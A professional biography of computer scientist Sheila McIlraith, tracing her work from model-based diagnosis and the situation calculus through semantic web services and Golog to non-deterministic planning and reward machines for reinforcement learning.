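# Sheila McIlraith: a professional biography, from knowledge representation to safe reinforcement learning

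## Doctoral research with Raymond Reiter on diagnosis and action, to 1997

Sheila McIlraith is a Canadian computer scientist who studies how machines can reason about actions and their consequences. In recent years she has also worked on AI safety. As of December 2026, according to her home page, she is a professor at the University of Toronto, a Canada CIFAR AI Chair at the Vector Institute for Artificial Intelligence, and an associate director and research lead of the university's Schwartz Reisman Institute for Technology and Society.

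The earliest publications on McIlraith's CV are a 1988 conference paper and a 1989 journal article. Both are about a mechanism for interpreting graphical data by qualitative modelling, which describes a quantity by its broad behaviour instead of its exact values. She then did her doctorate at Toronto under Raymond Reiter, completing it in spring 1997. Her thesis, *Towards a formal account of diagnostic problem solving*, is about what a program should conclude when a machine malfunctions and what the program should do next.

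### Reiter, logic and the situation calculus

In knowledge representation, a branch of AI, researchers write facts about the world in a formal language so that a program can reason with them. The facts are kept separate from the reasoning, so one description of a circuit can be used to predict its output, find a fault in it or plan a repair. The drawback is that somebody has to write the description, including much that people never bother to say.

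Reiter helped work out how to do this. He had devised default logic, a logic for conclusions that stand until something contradicts them. KR, the field's main conference, has had a Ray Reiter Best Paper Prize since 2004. In the early 1990s he and his Toronto colleagues were rebuilding the situation calculus, a logical language John McCarthy had proposed in the 1960s for describing how actions change the world.

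In the Toronto version, a situation is a history of actions. S0 is the initial situation, and do(a, s) is the situation that results from performing action a in situation s. A fluent is a fact that can change from one situation to another, and it takes the situation as an argument. For example, On(s) means that the lamp is on in s.

The hard part is saying what stays the same. If a program knows only that a switch turns the lamp on, it cannot conclude that painting the door leaves the lamp alone. To cover every such case by hand, an author would need a separate sentence for nearly every pairing of an action with a fluent. This is the frame problem. Reiter's answer, published in 1991, was to write a single "successor state axiom" for each fluent. For the lamp, and for any action a that is possible in s, it reads:

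On(do(a, s)) ≡ a = switch_on ∨ (On(s) ∧ a ≠ switch_off)

The lamp is on after an action exactly when the action switched it on, or it was on already and the action did not switch it off. The author therefore needs no separate sentence saying that painting the door leaves the lamp as it was. This assumes that the author has listed every way the lamp can come on or go off.

These axioms also allow regression, which uses repeated substitution to turn any question about the end of a sequence of actions into a question about its start. Suppose somebody switches the lamp on and then paints the door. By the axiom, the lamp is on after the painting if it was on before, and it was on before because the previous action was switch_on. McIlraith used regression throughout her doctoral work.

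### What counts as a diagnosis

Reiter also contributed a definition of diagnosis to McIlraith's subject. Many diagnostic programs of the time, such as the medical system MYCIN, encoded human experts' rules of thumb. Reiter (1987), in *A Theory of Diagnosis from First Principles*, instead assumed that the program has only a description of how the system should work and an observation that conflicts with it.

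His theory has three ingredients. SD, the system description, is a set of logical sentences about how the parts behave when they are normal. COMPONENTS is the list of parts. OBS is what somebody observed. A special predicate AB(c) means that component c is abnormal, and a typical sentence in SD has the form "if this is an inverter and it is not abnormal, its output is the opposite of its input". A diagnosis is then a minimal set Δ of components such that

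SD ∪ OBS ∪ {AB(c) : c in Δ} ∪ {¬AB(c) : c in COMPONENTS but not in Δ}

is consistent. In other words, assume that the parts in Δ are faulty and all the others work, and the contradiction between theory and observation disappears. The word "minimal" matters, since blaming every part at once would usually remove the contradiction too.

Two inverters are connected in series. The input is 1, so the wire between them should carry 0 and the final output should be 1, but the observed output is 0.

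| Assumption | Value on the middle wire | Fits the observed output of 0? |
|---|---|---|
| Both inverters work | 0 | No, the output would be 1 |
| Only the first is faulty | 1 | Yes |
| Only the second is faulty | 0 | Yes |
| Both are faulty | 0 or 1 | Yes, but not minimal |

There are two diagnoses, the first inverter alone and the second alone. To find diagnoses in larger systems, Reiter used conflict sets, which are groups of components that cannot all be normal, given the observation. Here the only conflict set contains both inverters. He proved that the diagnoses are exactly the minimal sets that share at least one member with every conflict set. He also gave a procedure that builds the diagnoses smallest first, calling a theorem prover whenever it needs a new conflict set.

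Reiter himself helped to expose a weakness in the definition. Once a description includes knowledge about how components fail, a list of minimal diagnoses no longer describes everything that could be wrong. *Characterizing Diagnoses and Systems* (de Kleer, Mackworth and Reiter, 1992) uses the same two inverters with the values swapped, input 0 and output 1. If nothing is known about how inverters fail, any superset of a minimal diagnosis is also possible, so the minimal diagnoses are enough to identify all the others. But suppose a broken inverter is known either to pass its input straight through or to stick at 0. The second inverter, if broken, can then output 1 only by receiving a 1, and a broken first inverter would turn the input of 0 into another 0. Either inverter could still be broken alone, but they could not both be broken.

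### Tests

The table shows that measuring the middle wire would identify the faulty inverter, assuming there is only one. A reading of 1 would mean the first inverter is faulty, and a reading of 0 would mean the second is. Measuring the input again would not help, because both diagnoses predict the same value there.

Reiter had proved several results about measurements of this kind. One was that a measurement rules out every diagnosis that predicted a different result but can also create new diagnoses. His example is a device with three multipliers and two adders, where the first observation leaves four diagnoses. Two predict that a certain multiplier outputs 6, and the other two predict 4. If the probe shows 5, all four are ruled out and replaced by four new ones, each with three faulty components. A measurement can never add single-fault diagnoses, however; it can only rule them out. Reiter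 ended his discussion by asking how a program might generate good tests for itself.

McIlraith's first work with Reiter was about tests. They presented *On Experiments for Hypothetical Reasoning* at a diagnosis workshop in Milan in October 1991, and a version with "Tests" replacing "Experiments" in the title appeared in the 1992 collection *Readings in Model-Based Diagnosis*. Both titles refer to hypothetical reasoning, which is broader than diagnosing circuits, since a candidate diagnosis is only one kind of hypothesis. A test is worth performing if its outcome can confirm a hypothesis, refute it or distinguish it from its rivals. According to her CV, McIlraith continued this work alone with *Generating Tests using Abduction*, presented at a workshop in 1993 and then at the KR conference in 1994. Abduction is reasoning backwards from an effect to an assumption that would explain it.

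In *Incorporating Action into Diagnostic Problem Solving (An Abridged Report)*, a symposium paper of March 1995, McIlraith argued that a theory of diagnosis must include a theory of action if testing and repair require actions that change the world, and that no formal theory of this kind yet existed. Her examples were a biopsy, which alters the patient, and checking a car's spark plugs, which means taking things apart. Probing a wire, by contrast, leaves a circuit unchanged.

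### Diagnosis as a story about what happened

That paper's example is a flashlight with three parts that can fail: the battery, the bulb and the connection. Its on-off axiom is the lamp axiom given above. Each "abnormal" fact also becomes a fluent, because parts can break and people can repair them. Dropping the flashlight or crushing the bulb breaks the bulb, and soaking the flashlight breaks the battery. Opening the flashlight breaks the connection, and closing it restores the connection.

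When a flashlight with three parts is on but gives no light, the older kind of diagnosis still works within a single situation. Before minimality is required, it allows seven possibilities, one for each combination of normal and abnormal parts except the one in which all three are normal. McIlraith added a second kind, which she called explanatory diagnosis. It is a sequence of actions, each possible when it occurs, that would have led from a known starting point to the current observation.

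If the flashlight was on at the start with all three parts normal, and now gives no light, any one of five actions would explain it: somebody turned it off, dropped it, soaked it, opened it or crushed the bulb. Her method derives these explanations directly from the successor state axioms. The remedy depends on which action occurred. A soaked flashlight needs a new battery, and a dropped one needs a new bulb. If somebody turned it off, nothing is broken, and a theory that can only name faulty parts cannot express that explanation.

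She also defined the reverse case, predictive diagnosis. If somebody crushed the bulb and then soaked the flashlight, then the bulb and battery are abnormal and the connection is sound. This conclusion is more certain than an explanatory one, provided that nothing else happened in the meantime.

Explanatory diagnosis has the same form as automated planning. A planner searches for actions that would achieve a goal, and with an observation in place of the goal, the same search finds past actions that could have led to it. Methods built for planners can therefore be used for diagnosis. Testing and repair also fit this scheme. In McIlraith's account, a repair is a plan to reach a state of the world, and diagnosis can itself be a plan to reach a state of knowledge. She returned to the idea in *Diagnosis as Planning Revisited* (Sohrabi, Baier and McIlraith, 2010), which established a formal correspondence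 between generating plans and computing diagnoses of systems that change over time.

In *Representing Actions and State Constraints in Model-Based Diagnosis*, a conference paper drawn from her doctoral work, McIlraith (1997) describes her thesis as using one combined representation of system and actions to characterize diagnosis, testing and repair. She had contributed an earlier paper on the same combination, *SD + Actions*, to the 1996 International Workshop on Principles of Diagnosis, where she won the best student paper award.

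### The ramification problem, solved "sometimes"

Combining the two was hard because a system description contains only statements about how things are, with no mention of change. In McIlraith's example, a simplified power plant, one statement is that if the power supply and the pump are normal and the pump is on, water enters the header (the vessel that feeds the boiler). The sentence describing the action of turning on the pump mentions only the pump. The water starts to flow as an indirect effect, or ramification, of that action. The ramification problem is how to derive such effects without listing them all by hand.

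An earlier proposal by Fangzhen Lin and Reiter was to accept whichever outcome changes the least. McIlraith (1997), in *A Closed-Form Solution to the Ramification Problem (Sometimes)*, showed what goes wrong. Three outcomes satisfy the rule equally well after the pump goes on:

- water enters the header;
- the power supply breaks, so no water need enter;
- the pump breaks, so no water need enter.

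Each involves one further change, and the rule gives no reason to prefer the first. People know from experience that switching on a pump does not normally break the power supply.

Her solution relied on the direction in which people write such rules. The engineer put the water on the right-hand side of the arrow because the rule is meant to determine whether water flows. Ordinary logic loses this information, since it treats "if A then B" as equivalent to "if not B then not A". McIlraith kept it by treating each rule as a partial definition of whatever stands to the right of its arrow. A fluent may change only through an action that affects it directly or through a rule that defines it. No rule in the example defines the power supply's condition, so turning on the pump cannot break the power supply.

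The rest is a mechanical procedure. For each fluent, gather everything that can make it true or false, assume that the list is complete, and compile it into one successor state axiom. In the power plant, water enters the header after an action exactly when one of these conditions holds:

- manual filling is on after the action;
- the power supply and pump are normal after the action, and the pump is on;
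- water was entering already, and the action did not stop the siphon that keeps it flowing.

The last step uses regression to replace each statement about the situation after an action with statements about the situation before it. "Closed-form" in the title means that the axioms already contain the answer, so the program need not compare possible outcomes each time it acts.

The "sometimes" is there because the method requires that the fluents can be arranged in layers, with the rules defining each one only in terms of fluents in lower layers. The power plant meets this condition. The state of the pump and the power supply is in the bottom layer, water in the header depends on it, and the alarm, which sounds when the boiler runs without water, depends on the water in the header. Two meshed gears would not meet it, because each turns if the other does, so neither can be in a lower layer.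 The method also requires that no possible action make the same fluent both true and false. Even when the method applies, the compiled axioms can become extremely long, in which case McIlraith recommended stopping before the last step and keeping the shorter, partly compiled versions.

McIlraith's method was restricted to layered rules, but she argued that these are common in descriptions of devices, which is plausible for plants where power drives a pump and the pump moves water. Several other researchers were attacking the same problem in the mid-1990s by writing causes explicitly into the logic, and she suspected that all the proposals would give the same answers within her restricted class. Her contribution was therefore mainly the form of her solution, a set of axioms that a program can use directly, produced from rules that engineers already write. She proved that the axioms follow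 from an independent definition of minimal change that ranks some changes above others, and that they reduce to Reiter's 1991 axioms when there are no indirect effects.

The journal version appeared in *Artificial Intelligence* in 2000. That same year, *Formulating diagnostic problem solving using an action language with narratives and sensing*, by Baral, McIlraith and Son, extended the account to observations made over time, where a candidate diagnosis must allow for unobserved actions and events. McIlraith had moved in February 1997 to California, where she adapted Golog, a programming language built on the situation calculus, to the web.

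## Stanford and Xerox PARC, 1997 to 2003

According to her CV, McIlraith was both a postdoctoral fellow in Stanford University's computer science department and a visiting scholar at Xerox PARC, a research centre in nearby Palo Alto, from February to December 1997. She became a research scientist at Stanford's Knowledge Systems Laboratory in January 1998 and a senior research scientist in 2002. She stayed until September 2003.

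The laboratory was an AI group within the computer science department that had grown out of the Heuristic Programming Project, the home of MYCIN and other early expert systems. Stanford University's March 2000 announcement, *Stanford symposium to explore artificial intelligence frontiers*, lists rule-based systems, knowledge-based planning and "expert-level advisers" among the areas of applied AI that speakers at the laboratory's anniversary would discuss.

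McIlraith's research on diagnosis now extended to hybrid systems, which mix continuous and discrete behaviour. In a photocopier, for example, roller speed varies continuously, while the controller switches between modes such as warming up and feeding paper. A worn roller may cause only a slight drift in timing, which a purely discrete description could miss. In March 1999 she helped chair a symposium at Stanford on AI and hybrid systems. In 2002 she and four colleagues published *Monitoring a Complex Physical System using a Hybrid Dynamic Bayes Net*. A dynamic Bayes net is a probabilistic model that a program can use to estimate a system's hidden condition from a stream of sensor readings. An older University of Toronto profile, *About Professor Sheila McIlraith*, mentions her work on programming "complex NASA space systems". A later notice from the university, *Sheila McIlraith receives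 Lifetime Achievement Award from Canadian AI Association* (2024), describes applications ranging from photocopiers to robots and spacecraft.

### Describing web services to programs

Her best-known work from Stanford is about the web. By 2000 websites were selling plane tickets and giving driving directions, but they were designed for people to read the pages and fill in the forms. A program that used such a site relied on code written by hand for that site to extract the answer from the page's layout. The code could fail if the layout changed.

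McIlraith, Son and Zeng (2001), in *Semantic Web Services*, proposed that sites should also publish formal descriptions of their services. This was part of a larger project, the Semantic Web, whose supporters wanted to give web content meanings that programs could interpret. The article names three tasks that such descriptions would let a program do:

- **Discovery:** find a service that sells tickets from San Francisco to Toronto and accepts a Diner's Club card.
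- **Execution:** buy a ticket on a particular flight, which requires knowing what information to send and how to interpret the reply.
- **Composition:** make all the arrangements for a conference trip, using several services together.

Composition needs the most information. Describing a bookshop's service only as a function, with a title and a card number as inputs and a confirmation as output, omits that the customer will own a book and owe money for it. McIlraith and colleagues therefore also treated each service as an action, with preconditions and effects, so that they could apply existing methods of reasoning about action. Companies were already developing standards for listing and calling services, but according to the article, industry had done little about composition.

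Programs also needed a shared vocabulary. One site might label a figure "salary" and another "wage", and a program would have no way to determine that the two labels meant the same thing. The proposed solution was an ontology, a formal vocabulary that arranges concepts into classes and subclasses. "Buy a United Airlines ticket" would be a subclass of "buy an airline ticket", which would be a subclass of "buy". It would inherit the customer, origin and destination from the classes above it, and United would have to add only the details specific to its own service, such as which airports it flies to.

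According to her CV, a 2010 survey found that the article was the most cited in the 25-year history of *IEEE Intelligent Systems*, which published it.

### DAML-S and OWL-S

The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) was funding the DARPA Agent Markup Language (DAML), a family of languages for the Semantic Web. McIlraith was a founder of the coalition that extended DAML to services. Its members came from universities and companies, including Stanford, Yale, Carnegie Mellon and Nokia. Ankolekar, Burstein, McIlraith and colleagues (2001) presented the first version, in *DAML-S*, at a symposium at Stanford in July of that year. The coalition later rebuilt the language on OWL, the ontology language of the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), and renamed it OWL-S.

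An OWL-S description has three parts. The profile describes what the service does, so that a program can decide whether to use it. A shop's profile might list a valid credit card as a precondition, the card number as an input, a receipt as an output and a charge to the card as an effect. The process model describes the steps of using the service and the conditions under which each outcome occurs. The grounding gives the technical details of the connection, such as message formats.

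Nothing in OWL-S required a service's profile and process model to agree. Martin, Burstein and colleagues (2004) give the example in *OWL-S* of a service whose profile advertises a travel agent but whose process model describes a bookseller. A program would select the service to book a trip and then receive a request for an ISBN. The description would still be valid OWL, and the fault would appear only when a program tried to use the service.

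That document is the coalition's submission to the W3C, dated 22 November 2004, after McIlraith had moved to Toronto. Nine organisations sponsored it, including Nokia, Toshiba and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. According to Cover Pages (2004), it was the first member submission on semantic web services, and the sponsors asked the W3C to consider it as input for a new working group. The W3C published the submission for discussion and stated that publication did not imply endorsement, and OWL-S never became a W3C standard.

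### Planning a trip with Golog

A program needs more than a common vocabulary to arrange a trip. In *Adapting Golog for Composition of Semantic Web Services*, McIlraith and Son (2002) observed that most people book travel in roughly the same way and could easily describe the steps, but that the job is hard to delegate because each traveller has so many constraints and preferences. They proposed writing the common procedure once and having a program adapt it to each traveller.

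They wrote the procedure in Golog. Researchers at Toronto had developed the language and its variants and used them mainly to program robots. The University of Toronto's September 2026 news article *Sheila McIlraith receives Test of Time Award for research on intelligent agents* explains that the two authors thought of the web as "a kind of robot". A service that reports driving times works as a sensor, while one that sells tickets acts on the world, as a robot's arm does.

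A trip from the 2001 article illustrates the method. Bob Chen, a member of the Knowledge Systems Laboratory, has to travel from San Francisco to Monterey on business. He prefers to drive if the journey takes less than three hours. If he flies, the laboratory requires him to use an American airline.

**The generic procedure.** An ordinary program dictates what to do next, but a Golog program can leave choices open. The travel procedure offers two ways of making the journey: buy a return air ticket and rent a car at the destination, or rent a car at the origin and drive there and back. It then books a hotel, emails the itinerary and updates an expense claim. To run a program δ, the interpreter has to find a situation s for which

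D ⊨ Do(δ, S0, s)

Here D is the logical theory of the available services and the traveller's circumstances. The formula means that, according to D, the program can start in S0 and finish in s. Since a situation is a history of actions, finding s also gives the list of services to call.

**The traveller's constraints.** In standard Golog, an action is allowed if it is possible. McIlraith and Son added a second condition, that it must also be desirable. Their own example is a traveller called Marielle, who shares Bob's three-hour rule and must also be at home on certain dates. For a ticket from o to d on date t, her constraints become:

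Desirable(buyAirTicket(o, d, t), s) ≡ driveTime(o, d, s) > 3 ∧ (d = home ∨ ¬mustBeHome(t, s))

She wants the ticket only if the drive would take more than three hours and the flight either brings her home or falls on a date when she is free to be away. Her original rule about dates was that she must never be away when she should be at home, which describes the world after the purchase. The method uses regression, as in McIlraith's thesis work, to turn that rule into a condition the interpreter can check before the purchase.

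The change added one condition to each action in the interpreter. This condition rules out unwanted options during the search, so the program does not have to generate complete itineraries and then discard most of them. But it handles only strict constraints. Marielle could not specify that she would rather avoid early flights but would take one if necessary, and the authors left such preferences to later work.

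If Bob's credit card is over its limit when the program reaches the car rental, an ordinary Golog sequence fails because the next action is impossible. McIlraith and Son added a connective, written as a colon, that has the interpreter search for actions that would make the next step possible, such as paying off part of the balance. They advised using it sparingly because an undirected search can take a long time.

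Whether Bob should fly depends on the driving time, which his software may not have at the start. A shared procedure cannot rely on one user's knowledge. McIlraith and Son called a program "knowledge self-sufficient" if, given its stated starting conditions, it never gets stuck for lack of information. It is physically self-sufficient if it can also be completed. They showed that regression and a theorem prover can check both properties for programs without loops. Programs with unlimited looping are harder to check, because ordinary first-order logic cannot express the conditions.

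The interpreter now has to choose between flying and driving. If it carried out every action immediately, it might buy a ticket and then discover that no car was available at the destination. If it planned everything without consulting any service, it would need a separate branch for every possible answer. The "middle-ground" interpreter actually calls the information services while it plans but only simulates purchases, so it can abandon an option without having paid for it.

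In the 2001 trace, from an earlier version of the system, the program gets a driving time of two hours from Yahoo's map service. This makes flying undesirable, so the program never applies the rule about American airlines. It finds eight rental cars in San Francisco and takes the first, from Hertz, because Bob has no constraints on cars. It then looks for a hotel in Monterey, fills in what it can of the expense claim and emails Bob his itinerary. In the 2002 design, the search produces a list of purchases, which the program can make or show to a person for approval.

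This works only if the information stays true until the program acts on it. McIlraith and Son thought this assumption was reasonable for flight schedules and shop merchandise, but not for stock prices. They proved that if the assumption holds and nothing else interferes, gathering the information first and making the purchases afterwards leads to the same result as interleaving the two. They suggested checking the information again during execution where the assumption might fail.

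The system ran on the live web, but commercial sites did not publish semantic descriptions, so the researchers used a separate program to extract answers from ordinary web pages. They were still writing most of the logical theories by hand. The system never bought anything, for what they called "obvious practical (and financial!) reasons". They reported that tests with different tasks and constraints had confirmed the method's ease and versatility, but they gave no success rates or comparison with other planners, so the paper's proofs are stronger evidence than its tests.

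### Later recognition and today's agents

The DAML-S paper won the Semantic Web Science Association's ten-year award in 2011 (ISWC, *SWSA 10-year award*, 2011). The association gives the prize to the highest-impact paper from the conference a decade earlier, and it judges impact mainly by citations, according to the University of Oxford's *Ian Horrocks wins Semantic Web Science Association 10 year award*. The award is therefore good evidence that the paper influenced other researchers, but much weaker evidence that websites adopted the language.

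In July 2026, at the KR conference in Lisbon, McIlraith and Son received the Test of Time Award for the Golog paper. According to KR Inc.'s *Awards*, the award recognizes papers at least 15 years old that have had a significant and lasting impact on the discipline or on the use of its techniques. McIlraith's CV lists her as a director since 2021 of KR Inc., the foundation that established the award.

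In its article on the award, the University of Toronto compares the paper with today's AI agents and places it "more than two decades before" their current surge. The task is similar. Zhou (2024), in a Carnegie Mellon University doctoral thesis on agents, gives arranging conference travel as an example of the tedious work they should take over, the same example McIlraith and Son had used. Many current agents also work in a similar way. They choose from a set of described tools, call some to get information and others to act, and sometimes ask for approval before a purchase.

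The main difference is how they choose actions. A modern agent uses a large language model trained on vast amounts of text, and its tool descriptions are largely in ordinary language. Bob could state his three-hour rule in a sentence, and nobody would have to write a travel procedure or axioms for him. But the model might overlook the rule, whereas the 2002 interpreter could not select an action that its theory marked as undesirable. That guarantee depended on the accuracy of the theory, which somebody had to write and maintain.

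Few website owners took on that work. In 2007 James Hendler, one of the Semantic Web's early advocates, asked where all the intelligent agents were. Beyatte (2026), in *The Web Was Built for Us. The Machines Want Their Own*, writes that agents still have to parse layouts designed for people. A language model can often read an unfamiliar page anyway, whereas the Stanford system needed extraction code to get a driving time from Yahoo.

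## Professor at Toronto from 2003: planning, reward machines and service to the field

McIlraith became an associate professor of computer science at the University of Toronto in November 2003. Some biographies, including the Canadian AI Association's *Expert profile*, give 2004, perhaps because she started late in the year. From March 2004 to February 2005 she was also a visiting associate professor at Stanford. According to her CV, she received tenure in July 2007 and became a full professor in July 2012. She was vice chair of the department from July 2011 to June 2013.

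In her first years at Toronto, McIlraith worked with her doctoral students Christian Fritz, Jorge Baier and Shirin Sohrabi on the flexible preferences that the 2002 Golog travel program could not handle. Her entry with Baier and Fahiem Bacchus in the 2006 International Planning Competition earned a distinction in the qualitative preferences track.

### Planning when actions can go wrong

A classical planner assumes that each action has one outcome, so a plan is a fixed list of actions. A robot that may drop the parcel it is trying to pick up instead needs a policy, which specifies an action for every situation that could arise. Researchers call this fully observable non-deterministic (FOND) planning when the robot can see which outcome occurred.

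The number of situations makes this difficult, since twenty facts that can each be true or false give 1,048,576 combinations. Christian Muise, then McIlraith's doctoral student, worked on this problem with her and J. Christopher Beck in *Improved Non-deterministic Planning by Exploiting State Relevance* (2012). Their planner, PRP, first finds a sequence of actions that would reach the goal if every outcome were favourable. It then works backwards from the goal by regression, the technique of McIlraith's thesis, to find the relevant part of the state, meaning the facts that each remaining step depends on.

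When the robot is holding the parcel and the post room door is open, the rest of the plan depends only on those two facts, not on whether the lights are on upstairs. PRP therefore stores one rule for "holding the parcel, door open", which applies whatever the other facts are. If an unlucky outcome leads to a situation that an existing rule covers, that situation needs no further planning. Otherwise PRP plans again from there and adds new rules.

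The paper won the 2022 Influential Paper Award of the International Conference on Automated Planning and Scheduling (ICAPS), which honours work presented there ten years earlier. The three authors published further work on the planner, *PRP Rebooted*, in 2024.

### From temporal goals to rewards

A classical goal describes only the final state. Many instructions also restrict what happens on the way, as in "bring coffee to the office without ever breaking a decoration". Linear temporal logic (LTL), a formal language for conditions that unfold over time, can express this. With ◇ for "eventually" and □ for "always", the instruction becomes:

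◇(coffee ∧ ◇office) ∧ □¬broken

In 2006 Baier and McIlraith published a way to use such goals with ordinary planners. They converted the formula into a finite automaton, which moves between a fixed number of states as events occur. The planner tracked the automaton's state as an additional fact about the world, and its goal became to reach an accepting state. In 2017 McIlraith's student Alberto Camacho, with Muise, Baier and others, extended planning with LTL goals to actions with uncertain outcomes.

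All of these planners needed a model of what each action does. In reinforcement learning, an agent starts without one and learns by trial and error to collect numerical reward. In the usual theory, the reward depends only on the current state, the action and the next state. The coffee task breaks this assumption if the state records only the agent's position, because entering the office should earn a reward only if the agent has already fetched coffee.

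Other researchers had already proposed converting an LTL formula into an automaton and rewarding the agent when the automaton reached an accepting state. In *Teaching Multiple Tasks to an RL Agent using LTL* (2018), McIlraith's student Rodrigo Toro Icarte, with Toryn Klassen, Richard Valenzano and McIlraith, instead split each formula into subtasks and had the agent learn all of them in parallel. Their method could reward the agent only for completing a task. Later that year the same four researchers introduced a more general device, the reward machine.

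### What a reward machine is

Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2018), in *Using Reward Machines for High-Level Task Specification and Decomposition in Reinforcement Learning*, started from the observation that somebody has to program the reward. Learning algorithms nevertheless treat it as a black box: the agent receives a number after each action and has no access to the code that produced it. A reward machine gives the learner that structure. In its simple form it consists of:

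- a finite set of states U, with a start state u₀;
- a set F of terminal states, which end the task;
- a set P of events that the agent can detect;
- a transition function δᵤ : U × 2ᴾ → U ∪ F, which gives the next state for any combination of events;
- a reward function δᵣ : U × 2ᴾ → ℝ, which gives the reward for that transition.

A separate labelling function determines which events have just occurred in the environment. In the coffee example, the agent moves around a grid with coffee machines, an office and decorations that break if it steps on them. The reward machine has two working states.

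| Machine state | Event | Next state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| u₀, no coffee yet | reaches coffee | u₁ | 0 |
| u₀ | breaks a decoration | end | 0 |
| u₀ | anything else | u₀ | 0 |
| u₁, has coffee | reaches the office | end | 1 |
| u₁ | breaks a decoration | end | 0 |
| u₁ | anything else | u₁ | 0 |

An agent that walks into the office without coffee stays in u₀ and gets no reward. If it then fetches coffee and comes back, it gets a reward of 1 for the same step into the office. The reward depends on the agent's history, but the machine's state records all of the history that matters. If the agent chooses its actions using both its position and the machine's state, the usual assumption holds again and any standard learning algorithm will work.

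The full definition replaces each numerical reward with a reward function, which can also depend on the agent's action. A robot might receive a small penalty for using too much force. The 2018 paper attached these functions to transitions. *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) attached them to states and added terminal states. The *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* (JAIR) published that longer paper in 2022.

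### One experience, several lessons

The algorithm of the 2018 paper builds on Q-learning, which keeps an estimate q of the total future reward for each action in each state. Future rewards count for less the later they arrive, according to a discount factor γ. Suppose the agent takes action a in position s and arrives at s′. For every machine state u, the algorithm looks up the state u′ that would have followed and the reward r that the agent would have received. It then moves its estimate towards a new value:

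q(s, u, a) ← r + γ max q(s′, u′, a′)

The maximum is over the next actions a′. If u′ is terminal, the new value is just r.

When the agent enters the office without coffee, ordinary Q-learning learns only that going to the office is a poor way to get coffee. The new algorithm also checks the table for u₁, finds that the same step would have earned 1, and raises its estimate for entering the office with coffee. By the time the agent finds coffee, it has already learned something about the way to the office.

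This reuse is valid because the machine's state affects only the reward. The agent moves through the grid the same way whether or not it has coffee, so the imagined experience has the same probabilities as a real one. Toro Icarte and colleagues proved that the method converges to an optimal policy when the estimates fit in a table and training continues indefinitely. This guarantee does not hold when a neural network replaces the table.

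The journal paper also uses the machine to give the agent bonuses before it finishes the task. An algorithm treats the machine as a small planning problem and calculates the value of each state. With γ = 0.9, u₁ has a value of 1 and u₀ has a value of 0.9. The algorithm uses these values to set a bonus of 0.09 for each step in which the machine stays in u₀ and 0.1 for each step in which it stays in u₁.

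The same formula gives a bonus of 1 to an agent that breaks a decoration while carrying coffee. Delivering the coffee earns the same bonus on top of the original reward, and wandering forever with the coffee earns 0.1 + 0.09 + 0.081 + …, which also adds up to 1. Every course of action from u₁ gains the same amount, so delivery is still the best one.

### Experiments

The 2018 experiments compared the algorithm with ordinary Q-learning and two hierarchical methods, which learn to reach one subgoal at a time. One of the hierarchical methods also used the reward machine to discard pointless subgoals. There were three test environments:

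- the office grid, with four tasks and 30 independent trials;
- a grid modelled on the game Minecraft, with ten tasks such as collecting wood and iron to make a bridge, tested on ten random maps with three trials each;
- a "water world" of moving coloured balls, where the agent had to touch balls in a given order, with ten tasks on ten random maps.

In the office environment, the new method quickly learned to perform all four tasks optimally. Q-learning had not found an optimal policy by the end of training, and the hierarchical methods converged to suboptimal ones. A hierarchical agent learns to reach the nearest coffee machine as fast as possible, even if going to another one would make the whole trip shorter. The new method also did best in the other two environments.

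For the journal paper, the authors ran 60 trials in the office and added a simulated cheetah-like robot with six joints. Its first task was to run back and forth between two points as often as possible in 1,000 steps, with a reward of 1,000 per lap. By the end of training, the agent that reused experience completed an average of nine laps over 20 runs, compared with about six for a hierarchical agent that used the reward machine. The hierarchical agent ran at full speed to each point and overshot it, while the agent that reused experience learned to slow down before turning. A standard algorithm without either technique was no better than random after 30 million steps, which took more than three days to compute.

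The second task was designed to favour the hierarchical method. The robot had to run through a series of points in one direction and earned its reward only at the last. The hierarchical agent reached that point in fewer than 90 steps. Reusing experience helped only a little, because the agent rarely learned anything about reaching a later point while trying to reach an earlier one.

These methods need fewer interactions with the environment but more computation for each. In the Minecraft grid, training on all ten tasks took 1.3 minutes with plain Q-learning and 49.2 minutes with reused experience. The extra computation is worthwhile when interactions are hard to collect, as with a physical robot, or when an ordinary learner would almost never find a reward. Camacho and colleagues later applied reward machines to camera-guided robot arms. In *Reward Machines for Vision-Based Robotic Manipulation*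 (2021), they report learning good policies for long tasks with a sixth of the training steps a standard deep learning method needed.

The journal paper won the 2023 IJCAI-JAIR Best Paper Prize, which goes to an outstanding paper from the journal's previous five years.

### Who supplies the machine and the detectors?

Somebody still has to write the reward machine or find a way to learn it. *LTL and Beyond* (2019), by Camacho, Toro Icarte and colleagues, shows how to translate LTL and several other formal languages into reward machines. A user can then write the task in a familiar language, and researchers need to develop learning algorithms for only one format. Also in 2019, Toro Icarte, McIlraith and others learned reward machines from the agent's experience by searching for a small machine that accounts for recorded sequences of events. Their method assumed that the agent already had correct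 event detectors.

The detectors are the harder problem. The journal paper assumes that they work perfectly, but calls this unrealistic for many real problems. A self-driving car, for example, has to judge from cameras and laser sensors whether a pedestrian is crossing, and it can be wrong. *Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024) removed the requirement for perfect detectors once the agent is in use. In its example, a mining robot must dig up gold and take it to a depot but cannot reliably distinguish gold from iron pyrite.

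The simplest method is to accept the detector's best guess. At one cell that contains pyrite, the robot puts the probability of gold at 0.6. It digs there, concludes that it has gold and heads for the depot with worthless rock. Tracking probabilities can also fail if the robot treats each reading as independent. After two digs at the same cell, its confidence that it has found gold rises to 1 − 0.4² = 0.84, and after five to about 0.99, even though the later readings only repeat the first mistake.

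Li and colleagues therefore proposed a third method, which estimates the machine's state directly from the whole history of observations. Such a model can take into account that the five digs were at the same place. The agent still needs correct rewards during training, so somebody must be able to check the results then.

Members of the group went further with *Ground-Compose-Reinforce* (2025), a system that learns what individual symbols mean from a small set of recorded trajectories. It can then combine those symbols to interpret reward machines for new tasks. This reduces the work of building detectors but still requires suitable recordings. Research on the problem continues in *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (November 2026).

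A finite machine also has limited memory. It cannot check, for example, that an agent has retraced a path that could be any length, because it would need a different state for every possible path. *Pushdown Reward Machines for Reinforcement Learning* (Varricchione, Klassen and colleagues, 2025) adds a stack, a memory in which only the top item is accessible. In the paper's example, an agent must find treasure in a maze and return the way it came. The machine adds each move to the stack on the way in. On the way back, it removes the moves one at a time, and the agent must make the opposite of each one.

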